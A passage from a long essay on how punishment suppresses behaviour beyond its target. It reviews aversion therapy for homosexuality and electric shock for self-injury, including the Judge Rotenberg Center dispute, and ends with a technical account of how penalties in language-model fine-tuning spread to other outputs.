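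Feldman and MacCulloch, at Crumpsall Hospital in Manchester, thought that earlier therapists had paid too little attention to research on learning. They wanted a habit that would last after the shocks stopped, and chose avoidance because animals that have learned to avoid shock are slow to stop doing so. Their patients saw a slide of a man and had a few seconds to remove it before a shock began. Feldman and MacCulloch sometimes showed a picture of a woman next, hoping that patients would come to associate her with relief. In their 1964 paper, excerpted in Mormonr's *BRT example of electric shocks in aversion therapy being used in research*, they called the technique "most promising".

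Three years later they published results for 43 patients, 41 of them men. According to Mormonr's *M. J. MacCulloch and M. P. Feldman reports a 58% success rate*, 36 finished treatment and 25 improved significantly. The 58 per cent is 25 out of all 43, so they fairly counted dropouts as failures. After treatment, 23 of the 25 were at 0 or 1 on the Kinsey scale, which runs from 0 for exclusively heterosexual to 6 for exclusively homosexual, and the improvement held for a year.

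No other team did nearly so well, and there are reasons to doubt the figure. According to Box Turtle Bulletin's *Today In History, 1967* (2016), James, Orwin and Turner reviewed it about ten years later and suspected that someone had screened the patients before referring them. A Kinsey rating also depends mostly on what the patient says, and many patients had good reason to say they were cured, particularly those whom a court had sent for treatment instead of prison.

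*Lesbian and bisexual women's experiences of aversion therapy in England*, by Spandler and Carr, traces two of the published successes, 18-year-old women who had been lovers and whom Feldman and MacCulloch treated one after the other. The published report recorded "very good improvement" in both, with no remaining homosexual fantasy, interest or practice. The second woman recognised herself in the report and later described what had happened to her. The psychologists had been so keen to treat her that they found her a summer job as a hospital receptionist, and she had about 20 sessions in her lunch breaks. Afterwards she took their advice and went on having relationships with men, with little success, and eventually she came out as a lesbian. Nobody knows how many of the other 24 successes were like her, but a one-year follow-up would easily miss a woman who was still doing her best to be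 heterosexual.

### What measurements of arousal found

Kurt Freund, a Czech psychiatrist, had a better way to check whether desire had changed: the penile plethysmograph, a device that detects small changes in the size of the penis. He invented it in the 1950s because army commanders suspected conscripts of pretending to be gay, and then used it on men he was treating for homosexuality. He gave these men nausea-inducing drugs while they looked at pictures of men, and testosterone while they looked at pictures of women. Williams, Marks and Pick report in *Can our sexual desires be transformed?* that the men kept responding to pictures of men however much conditioning they had. A few married successfully, but none said he was less attracted to men.

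The men who married changed their conduct but not their desire. Freund treated 67 men, but Williams and his co-authors do not say how many married or how large their responses were, so it is hard to judge how complete the failure was. Still, Freund was reporting that his own treatment had failed, which makes him easier to believe than a therapist reporting a success. He stopped believing that psychological treatment could change sexual preference and lobbied to decriminalise homosexuality, which Czechoslovakia did in 1961.

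British behaviourists largely ignored these results or quoted the most favourable parts. Neil McConaghy, a psychiatrist in Sydney, took them more seriously. In *Sex, Psychiatry and the Cold War*, Davison (2020) describes him as bisexual and directly inspired by Freund, and says both men considered themselves sympathetic to sexual minorities. McConaghy nevertheless gave aversion therapy to well over 200 people, and he was one of the very few to run randomised trials.

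In McConaghy's first trial, 40 men had either apomorphine or a shock treatment. He compared the change in 20 of them after therapy with the change in the other 20 over the same period, while they waited for treatment. His summary, reproduced in the B. H. Roberts Foundation's *Nathaniel McConaghy compares apomorphine and electroshock gay aversion therapies in 40 subjects*, reports that the treated men's arousal shifted significantly towards women. This appears to be evidence against the sceptics, so it matters how he measured the shift.

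*Subjective and Penile Plethysmography Responses to Aversion Therapy for Homosexuality* (McConaghy, Proctor and Barr, 1972) explains the method and reports a second trial, also of 40 men. Each man watched a film containing ten pictures of women and ten of men while a device recorded his response to each. Comparing each response to a woman with each response to a man gives 100 comparisons. The man's score is the number in which he responded more to the woman. A score of 0 means he always responded more to men, 50 means no preference, and 100 means he always responded more to women.

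Suppose a man's score rises from 20 before treatment to 35 afterwards. That is a shift in the heterosexual direction, but he still responds more to the man than to the woman in 65 of the 100 comparisons. His score can also rise without any new interest in women if he responds less to men.

In the second trial, two weeks after treatment with either apomorphine or Feldman and MacCulloch's method, the men responded significantly less to pictures of men, but their response to women had not changed significantly overall. McConaghy and his colleagues concluded that the treatment had not increased heterosexual feeling, and suggested that men who reported an increase were perhaps noticing feelings they already had. *Treatments of homosexuality in Britain since the 1950s* (King, Smith and Bartlett, 2004) quotes a clinical psychologist who said such patients were "psychologically castrated", because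 the treatment had inhibited their sexual behaviour and put nothing in its place.

The men's own reports were less stable than the measurements. These figures combine the two treatments:

| Reported desire for men | 2 weeks after treatment | 6 months or more after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| Reduced | 20 | 12 |
| Possibly reduced | 8 | 6 |
| Unchanged | 7 | 13 |
| Increased or possibly increased | 2 | 4 |
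| Unknown | 1 | 5 |

At two weeks, 30 of the 39 men who reported back said their desire for men had fallen or might have. At the later follow-up, 18 of 35 said so, and none said the desire had gone. Sexual contact with men had fallen or stopped for 19 of the 35, so by the men's own account their behaviour had changed about as often as their desire. Hope or politeness to the doctors probably inflated the early reports, since measured arousal did not return towards its old level over the same months. Two of the men listed as unknown had telephoned to say that treatment had worked completely, but they refused to come in for the test.

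In this trial, a measurable response to men fell, and it fell more in the participants who reported less desire. That doesn't fit the simplest sceptical view, that only what participants did and said ever changed. Conditioning is still a poor explanation of the fall, for several reasons.

*Aversive Therapy of Homosexuality*, McConaghy's review of three of his investigations, found little difference between the various forms of treatment. If gay men had learned as Garcia's rats did, shock should have put them off pictures much more effectively than nausea did. McConaghy also tested whether men who conditioned easily changed more. In the film, a green triangle always appeared before the men and a red circle before the women, and many patients began to respond to the shapes themselves. Those who responded most strongly were more likely to report a loss of desire at two weeks, but not at six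 months, and his first trial had produced a different set of correlations. He attributed all the correlations to chance. The test is imperfect because it measured how readily men learned to expect something arousing, and a man who learned that slowly might still learn fear quickly.

*Is a homosexual orientation irreversible?* (1976) covers four of McConaghy's randomised trials. In the last, some patients had a "positive conditioning" procedure with nothing aversive in it. Patients who had aversion therapy, which used shock or nausea, reported a significantly greater reduction in homosexual feelings and behaviour than those who had positive conditioning. But their measured arousal changed no more than that of the other group, and it remained clearly different from that of heterosexual men. This is the best evidence in the clinical record for doubting that aversion therapy changed desire.

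The fall in the 1972 trial still needs explaining. The men on the waiting list had seen only the assessment film, whereas those in the avoidance group also saw pictures of men 420 times in five days and may have become bored with them. They may also have been uneasy at being back in the hospital where they had been treated, since fear reduces most kinds of reward-seeking. Remembering his week in hospital, a man in a different treatment programme said, "I don't think I could have had an erection for any reason". In a letter to the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, *Aversion Therapy for Homosexual Impulses*, another researcher objected that a man's erections in an experiment are not an objective index of his orientation. The objection applies to failures as much as to successes, but it is less serious when the same people test both groups in the same laboratory.

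### Whether other kinds of arousal fell

Isaac Marks and Michael Gelder, at the Institute of Psychiatry in London, gave electric aversion therapy to men with fetishes and men who dressed in women's clothes. Their design could show directly how far sexual suppression spreads because, as they pointed out in *Transvestism and Fetishism* (1967), a therapist can treat such a man's attractions one at a time. Suppose a man is aroused by stockings, shoes and his wife, and receives shocks only with the stockings. If punishment suppresses behaviour in general, his response to all three should fall. If suppression spreads by similarity, his response to shoes should fall more than his response to his wife. If he has learned only about the stockings, only his response to them should fall until the therapist starts on the shoes.

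*Aversion Therapy*, a letter published in reply, says the study had only five patients and questions why anyone treated them at all. This was a reasonable question, since wearing women's clothes harms nobody. Davison and colleagues point out that psychiatrists of the time put cross-dressing and same-sex desire in the same category as sexual assault, and that some of the patients they called transvestites would now be recognised as trans.

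*Sexual Deviants Two Years after Electric Aversion* (Marks, Gelder and Bancroft, 1970) reported the London group's results for 24 patients with transvestism, fetishism or sado-masochism. Treatment had reduced the patients' symptoms, it concluded, and the aversion itself appeared to be responsible rather than the attention or the hospital stay. If this is right, a fetish may be easier to suppress than an orientation. A man who loses a stocking fetish can still be attracted to women, whereas Freund's patients had no other strong attraction to turn to. But the therapists were judging their own treatment, and the sceptics would want a comparison like McConaghy's before accepting the claim.

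McConaghy's second trial also measured the men's arousal to pictures of women. The treatment never paired these pictures with shock or nausea, so a fall in that response would be collateral suppression. The response fell in the men who had responded positively to women before treatment, but rose in those whose penises had at first shrunk slightly at the pictures.

The first of these changes may only reflect an unreliable measure, rather than spreading suppression. When 20 of the men watched the film twice before any treatment, their responses to women on the two occasions had a correlation of only 0.39, where 1 would mean that the men kept exactly the same order. With a measure this unreliable, men who score unusually high or low one day will probably score closer to the average the next time, even without treatment. This effect, called regression to the mean, would produce both of the changes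 that McConaghy saw. In his first trial, moreover, the men who already responded to women tended to respond more to them after treatment.

Regression to the mean may also explain why some patients in both trials scored as more homosexual on his scale after treatment, which puzzled him. Ten patients did so in the second trial. In the first, all the patients whose scores fell had started above 40, near the heterosexual half of the scale, and so had more room to fall.

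The men's own reports are more reassuring about ordinary arousal. Of the 35 who reported after six months or more, only one thought that his desire for women might have fallen. So the trials give no good evidence that aversion therapy reduced attraction in general. Their outcomes covered desire and sexual relations, but not friendship, mood or trust in doctors. McConaghy and his colleagues reported no significant complications, even though three men had walked out within days.

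### Avoidance, shame and concealment

To learn about other losses we have to rely on people's memories, and a patient who says that treatment "put him off" sex may mean several things. He may have lost the desire itself. He may still feel desire but keep away from whatever arouses it, or feel it and be ashamed. Or he may be living much as before and have stopped telling anyone. The differences would show up in different places:

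| | Private desire | Contact with people he is attracted to | What he tells the therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of desire | Lower | Usually lower | That he feels less |
| Avoidance | Much as before | Lower | That he keeps away |
| Shame | Much as before | Higher or lower | Possibly less than the truth |
| Concealment | Much as before | Much as before, but hidden | That he is cured |

The clearest accounts of avoidance come from about ten women whom Spandler and Carr found in archives, surveys and published papers. Maureen was a teenager in the early 1960s when her mother consented to the treatment against Maureen's will. For six weeks, staff showed her pictures of women on a screen while giving her electric shocks and injections that made her sick. She recalled becoming ill at the sight of women "doing anything", and for three months she could not bear to be near them. She did not come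 to like men. Janice, who was 20 when a hospital in Chichester treated her in 1964, gave nearly the same account, including the three months of avoidance.

Avoiding all women goes far beyond the target, since it would include friends, relatives and nurses. It also fits the intermediate view rather well, because the pictures all showed women and the avoidance spread to everyone who shared that feature, while men remained as unattractive as before. The nausea became associated with a sight rather than a taste, as it did for the chemotherapy patients who felt sick on seeing the hospital. The evidence is thinner than two cases would suggest, because the accounts use such similar words that Spandler and Carr considered whether Maureen and Janice were the same person, though they decided this was unlikely.

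Janice's avoidance wore off, and her affair with another patient never really stopped. But she was never honest with her psychiatrists again. She had "learnt to be crafty", and a clinician who relied on her answers would have recorded a cure.

An experimenter would expect concealment like Janice's, because a patient who admitted to still desiring women could expect more treatment, while one who denied it could go home. Staff meant to punish desire, but they could not see it, so in practice they punished admitting to it. One psychiatrist told King and colleagues that patients from the courts "were motivated to say things that weren't actually true". Some staff also believed that talking to patients would weaken the treatment, so they had little chance of hearing about its other effects. The fall in candour was itself collateral suppression, since the treatment discouraged patients from speaking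 honestly to their doctors, which is harmless.

King's team interviewed 30 of the 44 professionals they had identified. Most doubted that the treatment had worked, and several felt guilty about it. A few still defended it. One psychiatrist recalled a young man who was "completely cured" and married a woman. She turned out to be a lesbian, and the clinic then treated her too. The professionals had strong reason to play down harm while they were building careers on the method, and perhaps some reason to exaggerate their early doubts once it was in disgrace.

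The same researchers interviewed 29 former patients, all but one of them men, for a companion paper (Smith, King and Bartlett, 2004). Eleven had received electric shocks and four apomorphine. The others had received different treatments, including psychoanalysis, hormones and religious counselling, so not all the findings concern aversion therapy. None said that treatment had benefited them directly. Three men had given up sex altogether and blamed the treatment. A fourth was celibate and content, and said that his hobbies had been the main pleasure of his life. The other three were unhappy about giving up sex, which suggests that they still wanted it or at least missed wanting it. Avoidance may therefore be a better description than simple loss of desire, though interviews decades later cannot settle the question.

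Others married, hoping that a wife would complete the cure. All of these marriages ended in divorce for sexual incompatibility except one, which was essentially sexless. One husband described a tender, platonic love for his wife, while his feelings for men mounted "by the day". His desire had not changed, although his conduct had changed about as much as it could. The marriage also harmed his wife, and he feared that he had wasted her life.

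In *Queer treatments*, an oral history of seven men aged 65 to 97, all seven reported the same desires and behaviour as before treatment, and all were left emotionally troubled. A treatment can therefore do harm even when it completely fails to suppress its target.

Shame is the hardest of the four to attribute to treatment, because most patients were ashamed before they arrived, and that was often why they came. Half of the people whom Smith and colleagues interviewed were still receiving psychological help, but they had grown up with hostile families and newspapers, and the study had no comparison group of untreated gay men of the same age. One patient, who blamed the treatment for his lack of self-worth, made a rough comparison with his gay friends, none of whom felt the same. Therapists in some clinics also used shame as part of the method, teaching patients to interrupt a homosexual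 thought by imagining that the police had arrested them or that their families had found out.

Some of the worst harm had little to do with conditioning. The man who compared himself with his friends had kept asking his psychiatrist when he would improve. She finally told him she had never expected the treatment to work and that he should go home and tell his wife he was gay. He left the hospital and immediately tried to kill himself. Another interviewee's brother died in hospital from the side effects of apomorphine. A 1973 letter to *Gay News* implied that a woman in the north-east of England had killed herself after aversion therapy, though Spandler and Carr could not confirm it.

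Samples like these are small, and people chose to join them. Those whom treatment hurt most may have been the most willing to talk, while others had died or emigrated, and anyone who had become heterosexual had little reason to answer an advertisement in a gay magazine. A survey from 1967, closer to the events, included 44 women, three of whom had received aversion therapy. All three were still attracted to women, but two said that treatment had been of some or great help. They may have valued the attention, or the feeling of having tried, which one of the men also found comforting. The interviews therefore can't show what proportion of patients suffered lasting harm, but they are much better evidence that some did and that the published trials had no way of detecting it.

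Jeremy Gavins was a schoolboy when he underwent shock therapy to "cure" his homosexuality, in about 1972. He was quite happy as he was and had not wanted a cure, but his school threatened to expel him. The weekly sessions went on for months, according to Wellcome Collection, and his arm twisted with each shock. More than fifty years later he told PinkNews, in *Man tells of horror experiencing shock therapy to 'cure' homosexuality* (2025), that the treatment was in the past but his body remembered it.

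Trust in doctors may have fallen even among people who never had the treatment. Spandler and Carr think stories about it probably spread through gay and lesbian bars and groups, and left some people afraid to seek help from mental health services for any problem.

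## Self-injury and disability: what else changed when behaviour was punished

Staff who shocked disabled people for injuring themselves came closer than other clinicians to repeating the two-lever experiment on people. A man would be shocked when he hit his own head but not when he picked up a cup. If a strict contingency protects harmless behaviour in people, as it can in rats, he should have kept picking up cups. Most published studies suggest he would have, and some report that harmless behaviour increased. But the studies are small, the people who gave the shocks usually decided what else to record, and many of the people shocked could not say how they felt.

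### What the first studies recorded

Ivar Lovaas, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, used shock on autistic children in the 1960s. According to *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, two of whose authors had worked with him for years, he did so because some children then spent 24 hours a day in restraints to stop them from hurting themselves, and because a shock was brief and its strength easy to measure. By the 1970s he had replaced shock with a spank, and by the end of that decade his project had stopped spanking too.

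The same paper says that Lovaas used shock for life-threatening self-injury and not for repetitive behaviour, which is not true of all his work. In 1965 he and two colleagues published an experiment in which they shocked five-year-old twins for repetitive movements and tantrums. They also taught the boys to escape shock by going to an adult. Afterwards the twins sought adults out more and seemed more affectionate. Estes's theory suggests that this apparent benefit may have arisen because adults had made the pain stop, since fear doesn't suppress acts that keep pain away.

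Lovaas and Simmons reported in *Manipulation of self-destruction in three retarded children* (1969) that when they shocked children for hurting themselves, the self-injury stopped immediately, but it came back when the shocks ended. They also recorded how much the children whined and avoided the adult who was with them. Both behaviours decreased, which they considered clinically desirable.

The falls in whining and in pulling away from adults are both hard to interpret. A child might whine less because he feels better, or because he has become afraid to make a noise. He might stop pulling away from an adult because he likes her, or because he has learned that it is safer to keep still. For a child who cannot talk, whining and pulling away are also two of the few ways to object to a treatment. So the side effects that counted in favour of shock could have been collateral suppression, and we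 can't tell from the direction of the change whether they were.

The study did have one strength that most trials of aversion therapy lacked. As in Wilson's studies of drinkers, the researchers introduced the shocks and later withdrew them, so they could see whether other behaviour changed at the same times. But this method is poor at detecting lasting harm. A child who came to fear adults in general would still fear them after the shocks ended, so withdrawing the shocks would not reveal that they had caused the fear.

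In other parts of the study, Lovaas and Simmons let children hurt themselves alone in a room until, over several days, they stopped. They also encouraged self-injury by giving it attention, to see whether it would increase, and it did. This matters for collateral suppression because it shows that self-injury can be a way of getting people to respond. A child might call out or tug a sleeve for the same reason, and shocking him for self-injury could make him do these things more or frighten him out of trying.

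Todd Risley's 1968 study is the most quoted favourable case. Its subject was a six-year-old girl who kept climbing on furniture and risked a serious fall. Removing her from company and rewarding her for doing other things both failed, so Risley used shock, which stopped the climbing. He looked for suppression of her other behaviour and found none. Once punishment had stopped the climbing and her constant rocking, she learned new skills more easily, which he considered the most important side effect.

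Once she stopped climbing the bookcase, she had more time to look at the teacher, just as a rat that gives up one lever has more time for the other. The teacher was also rewarding her for learning. She may therefore have learned faster despite some fear. Her progress is still good evidence against the strongest form of the general view, according to which a frightened child would work less for every kind of reward.

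Behaviour analysts soon concluded from such cases that the side effects of punishment were mostly good. *A case for the selective reinforcement of punishment* (1968), a conference paper by Donald Baer, describes the side effects in the work of Risley and Lovaas as almost entirely desirable. In 1976, Lichstein and Schreibman reviewed studies of shock with autistic children and found that most of the reported side effects were positive, such as more social behaviour and better mood. The negative ones included fear of the shock device, distress, and increases in other unwanted behaviour. Pavlovian conditioning would produce fear of the device, and this fear is fairly specific, since a child can be afraid of the device without being afraid of the person beside it.

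Investigators sometimes published bad results too, as Mayhew and Harris did in 1978 in *Some negative side effects of a punishment procedure for stereotyped behavior*. In a 2002 review of research on punishment, Lerman and Vorndran found reports of unpunished behaviour both rising and falling, and too little applied research for a clinician to know which to expect. Their conclusion is weaker than Baer's but better supported by the evidence.

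### Rooms, staff and delays

The children in the 1969 study stopped hurting themselves only in the places where they had been shocked and with the people who had shocked them. A learner who has worked out when an act brings shock behaves this way, but it meant that a child who was safe in the laboratory went back to hitting himself on the ward.

Vorndran and Lerman found a similar limit in 2006, with two people whose problem behaviour seemed to provide its own reward. They repeatedly paired a mild consequence that had not reduced the behaviour with a more unpleasant one that had. The mild consequence then suppressed the behaviour by itself. The effect carried over to other therapists for both people, but for one of them it did not carry over to a second setting until the researchers repeated the pairing there.

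The experiment had only two participants, but it bears on both sides of the argument. The effect did not carry over, which suggests that punishment by a therapist in one room may not affect behaviour in the next room, including harmless behaviour. The pairing did work, which supports Skinner and Sidman's argument that whatever accompanies a strong punishment can come to punish too. The researchers gave a mild consequence that power deliberately, but a therapist's frown or footsteps could acquire it by accident.

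Clinicians who want self-injury to stop everywhere therefore have a reason to punish it everywhere, whichever staff are present. A device that the person wears all day makes this possible, but it also leaves them no safe places. Under the general view, every room should then come to signal shock, which would be disastrous. This outcome can be avoided under the Rescorla–Wagner rule if the act predicts the shock well. If shock follows hitting in the kitchen, the bedroom and the garden, and never comes otherwise, hitting is the only thing that all the shocks have in common.

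An automatic device gives the act its best chance of being that predictor. The Self-Injurious Behavior Inhibiting System, which Linscheid and colleagues evaluated in 1990, had a sensor on the head that detected a blow and triggered a shock to the arm or leg, without a therapist having to notice the blow, judge it or walk over. They tested it on five people who had severely injured their heads for years despite other treatments, and the self-injury almost stopped in all five. In 1994 Linscheid and others published a paper on the device's positive side effects. If those effects were real, they fit the specific view, which predicts them for a device that responds to one act, immediately and every time.

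At the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts, by contrast, staff decide when to give each shock. In their 2023 defence, Blenkush and colleagues explain that staff use a quicker procedure when shock treatment begins. Once the behaviour has become rare, staff check that it really happened before giving a shock. The checks prevent mistakes but delay the shock, which the Center allows for up to two minutes. The staff say that the delay is usually much shorter and that signals fill the time between the behaviour and the shock.

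Either choice can weaken the contingency. Skipping the checks makes a resident more likely to get a shock for something he did not do, while making them gives him time to do several harmless things before the shock arrives. Suppose he hits his leg, sits down, answers a question and reaches for a book, and the shock comes 60 seconds after the blow. The shock then follows the reaching much more closely than the hitting. A signal right after the blow would help him connect the blow with the shock, but he might then learn mostly about the signal, as rats did when a tone came between press and shock. People who understand an explanation need not have this trouble, since a delay of a few seconds did no harm in the pirate game. But many people treated for self-injury have little language, so an explanation may not make up for a poor contingency.

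### Why the favourable record is weak

These studies are too small to rule out common side effects, even if every report is accurate. Suppose that shock makes one person in four withdrawn. The chance that a study of five people includes nobody who becomes withdrawn is 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent. For a study of three it is 42 per cent. Pooling Risley's girl, the three children in the 1969 study and the five people with the automatic device would still leave about a 7.5 per cent chance of missing the effect. A report of no harm in a study this size is therefore almost no evidence against harms that affect one person in ten.

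The Rotenberg Center's staff have far more cases, and two of them published a paper on 173 in 2020. More cases make rare side effects easier to detect, but only if someone measures the right behaviour. The 2023 defence describes one resident, "Ms. A", in detail. She had 123,784 recorded destructive behaviours, 5,354 violent restraints, 20 drug treatments and 329 variations of behavioural treatment over several decades, and she had caused 343 injuries to staff. According to Blenkush and colleagues, shock stopped the behaviour at once in 2019, which they call a miracle. The figures are strong evidence that she was suffering and that little else had worked. But they all concern the target behaviour or attempts to control it, so they don't show whether she talked, laughed or went outside more or less often afterwards.

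She may well have done all of these more, because a person in restraints can do almost nothing. That is a real benefit, and it also makes collateral suppression hard to see. The invented figures below are for someone whose treatment ends most of his restraint but also makes him quieter:

| | Before treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a day out of restraint | 2 | 12 |
| Remarks per hour out of restraint | 20 | 10 |
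| Remarks per day | 40 | 120 |

He talks three times as much per day as before, so his family would reasonably say that treatment has made him more outgoing. But he talks half as much per hour when he is free to talk, which could be a sign of fear. The daily total matters more to him, but the hourly rate is the better test of whether shock suppressed his speech, and it would show whether another way of ending the restraint might have let him talk even more.

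Rewards also make the effects of punishment harder to identify. According to *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, the guiding rule in the project Lovaas ran after he gave up shock was at least 100 rewards for every punishment. If children in such a programme smile and speak more, the rewards are a more obvious explanation than the punishment. To isolate the effect of punishment, an investigator would have to keep the rewards constant while adding and removing the punishment.

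Rewards can also reduce self-injury without shock. Carr, Robinson and colleagues (1990), in *Positive Approaches to the Treatment of Severe Behavior Problems*, reviewed nearly 100 articles on such methods. In one method, a child gets a favourite food and praise whenever ten seconds pass without head-banging, and the clock restarts if he bangs his head. In another, a boy who slaps his face learns to draw, and staff reward him while both his hands are busy with the paper and crayon. In a third, staff first find out what the person gets from hurting himself. If he bangs his head to bring somebody over, they teach him to tap a shoulder instead, and they come when he does.

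The third method addresses the shared motive directly. It gives the person a harmless way to satisfy his wish for company, without trying to suppress that wish, whereas shock for head-banging gives him no new way to ask for company. Some of the desirable side effects of shock also look less impressive by comparison, because increasing communication is the purpose of this treatment, which causes no pain. Carr and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had not worked out why several of these methods reduce problem behaviour.

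Selective publication probably makes all the treatments look better than they were, though nobody knows by how much. A clinician whose patient stopped biting himself but then sat in a corner had a less attractive paper to write than one whose patient stopped and started to play, and may have had a reason not to write it. Mayhew and Harris did publish negative results, but there may be many more in clinic files.

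Most of the trials on gay men at least asked the patients how they felt, however unreliable the answers were. Many people who injure themselves severely can't answer such a question. An observer can count cries and flinches, but will easily miss a person who is frightened and quiet. Conditioned suppression would make people quiet, so the absence of complaints is no evidence that they were content.

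### The dispute over the Rotenberg Center

Defenders of the Center rightly point out that the usual alternatives for the most severe cases, heavy medication and physical restraint, can also suppress a great deal of harmless behaviour. Blenkush and colleagues describe a client in his twenties, weighing over 250 pounds, whom six to eight staff still had to restrain every day after more than a decade of other treatments. If shock let him walk around freely, it may have restricted his ordinary life less than the treatments it replaced.

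They also object to comparisons with easier cases. Critics of shock had cited a study in which 20 people learned to communicate in place of problem behaviour, and only one needed punishment as well. The participants were outpatients with an average age of 7.7, so they were very different from the man in his twenties. A leading textbook claimed that even life-threatening behaviour can be treated without painful events. Blenkush and his co-authors reply that none of the studies it cites compared the milder methods with shock. This criticism is fair, but their own claim is also unproved without that comparison, because nobody knows how many residents would have done as well with the best available alternative.

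A task force of the behaviour analysts' association found that the evidence did not support "a wholesale ban of the procedure", although it would allow shock only under very restrictive conditions. It also found mistakes in a paper on side effects that several professional groups had relied on when they condemned shock. The association's council then offered two positions, one opposing shock except in extreme circumstances and the other opposing it in all circumstances, and the second prevailed. The Center's staff saw this as ideology overruling science. But a profession can accept that a treatment sometimes works and still decline to inflict it, particularly on people who cannot refuse it.

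The task force wrote that staff do not obtain residents' assent to the shocks. Blenkush and his colleagues call this inaccurate, because a judge considers each resident's expressed preferences, likely side effects and prospects, and a lawyer represents the resident. That process is more careful than what many people on antipsychotic drugs get, but it still lets a judge approve shocks for someone who has refused them. The paper gives no figures for how many residents refused.

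Boston 25 News' *MA court rules in favor of center providing controversial skin shocks* notes that former residents have protested against the shocks for years. Some have described constant fear of the device, and nightmares long after they left. Their accounts cannot show how common such harm is, but former residents can describe what an observer would miss.

The best-documented case is that of Andre McCollins, whom staff shocked 31 times in one day in 2002, when he was 18. A jury watched the video ten years later. Staff first shocked him after he did not take off his coat. Many of the later shocks were for tensing his muscles or shouting, which are natural reactions when one expects another shock. A person treated like this might stop shouting or tensing, and no theory of conditioning is needed to explain why. That suppression would not count as collateral, because staff had targeted those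 acts, and a strict contingency protects only the behaviour that staff do not target.

Some of the shocks were not contingent on anything the residents did. In 2007 a caller posing as a supervisor persuaded staff at one of the Center's homes to shock two residents, one 77 times and the other 29 times. From the residents' point of view, these shocks were like the random ones in the laboratory experiments, which make the whole place where they happen frightening.

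Critics, including two United Nations special rapporteurs on torture, have called the practice torture, according to testimony by MAMH (2023), a Massachusetts mental health association. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has based its case on risk. One of its officials told RAPS, a society for specialists in regulation, that the devices could cause depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder as well as pain and burns. Depression and anxiety often make people do less of what they used to enjoy, so some of these harms would show up as collateral suppression if researchers measured it.

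The FDA banned the devices for self-injury and aggression in March 2020. Disability Scoop's *Court Throws Out FDA Ban On Shock Devices* (2021) reports that a federal appeals court overturned the ban the next year, ruling two to one that the agency had exceeded its authority. The judges objected that the ban covered only some uses of a device that remained legal for others. Congress changed the law in 2022 to allow bans of this kind, and the FDA proposed a new one in 2024. The Administration for Community Living, a federal agency, explains that the proposal would not affect shock devices used to help people quit smoking, which descend from aversion therapy.

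The FDA planned to finish the new rule in May 2026, but *FDA Misses Deadline to Ban Electric Shock Devices* (2026) reports that it did not. In early June there was still no federal ban in force and no new date for one. The number of people affected has hardly changed since 2024, when the FDA estimated that about 50 people had treatment plans that allowed for shock. In 2026, a spokesperson for the Center said that 54 of its 347 residents receive shocks, according to Puresource News.

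Massachusetts has not stopped the practice either. In September 2023 the state's highest court unanimously upheld an earlier finding that officials had regulated the Center in bad faith, though it left room for future challenges (Pierson, 2023, *Massachusetts top court allows electric shock therapy for disabled patients*). Under the ruling, the Center can shock new residents if a court approves each case. State legislators have let at least one bill to ban the shocks die in committee. A newer bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act requiring licensure for use of graduated electronic decelerators* (2025), would require a licence to use the devices.

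## How a penalty in fine-tuning can reach other outputs

The staff who shocked people for hurting themselves could only guess what else the shocks had taught those people, but a developer who penalises one output of a language model can estimate the effect on any other output with a short calculation. This calculation shows that a penalty can suppress harmless outputs without anything like fear being involved.

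### Fine-tuning and its penalties

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program picks one of the tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For long answers this probability is tiny, so researchers work with its natural logarithm. When the log-probability falls by 1, the probability drops to about 37 per cent of what it was. All these probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that developers first set by training the model on a huge amount of text.

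Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights with a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good answers, and the training program changes the weights to make those answers more probable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this positive learning in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. A penalty makes selected outputs less probable, which they call negative learning.

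In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program or person scores them. A common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model answer the same question several times and judges each answer against the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight answers to a maths problem are right, and right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and penalises the rest. If the rewards allow for degrees of quality, a decent answer also gets a penalty if its reward is below the group's average.

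In preference training, a person or another model judges which of two answers is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then widens the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities beyond what it was before training. DPO penalizes the rejected answer, and the penalty weakens once the gap has grown large.

The crudest penalty is gradient ascent on unwanted text, which developers use to remove private or harmful information from a model. It reverses the usual training step, so the text becomes less probable. Because the text's log-probability can fall without limit, some versions weaken the penalty as the text becomes unlikely.

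Training a model to refuse does not always involve a penalty. If a developer fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, the training directly raises only the probability of the refusals. Harmful answers become less likely because the probabilities must add up to 1. This is more like rewarding a boy for drawing than shocking him for slapping his face. Refusal training does involve a penalty if the developer uses DPO, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the harmful one as the rejected answer.

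### The effect of one penalty on another output

Write θ for the model's weights and π(y|x) for the probability it gives to answer y after prompt x. The gradient, ∇log π(y|x), is a list with one number for each weight, showing how fast the log-probability of y rises as that weight increases. To penalise y, the program takes a step in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − η∇log π(y|x)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Now take any other answer y′ to any prompt x′. If the step is small, we can estimate the change in its log-probability by multiplying each weight's change by the matching number in the gradient of y′ and adding up the results:

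Δlog π(y′|x′) ≈ −η⟨∇log π(y′|x′), ∇log π(y|x)⟩

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If raising the same weights makes both outputs more probable, the inner product is positive, and penalising y makes y′ less probable too. If the outputs depend on different weights, the inner product is near 0 and the probability of y′ hardly changes. If raising the same weights makes one output more probable and the other less, the inner product is negative, and penalising y makes y′ more probable.

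Shared features tend to make the inner product positive, and the formula has no term for whether an output is harmful. If a developer penalises a rude answer to a question about bread, the penalty reduces the contribution of the weights that make the answer rude and of those that supply words such as "flour" and "oven". A polite answer about bread may therefore become less probable too.

Wang and colleagues compared an estimate of this kind with the actual effect of single updates at many points during DPO and a form of reinforcement learning. The two agreed almost perfectly. This supports the formula for single steps, but the gradients change during training, so the effects of many steps can differ from the effect of the first.

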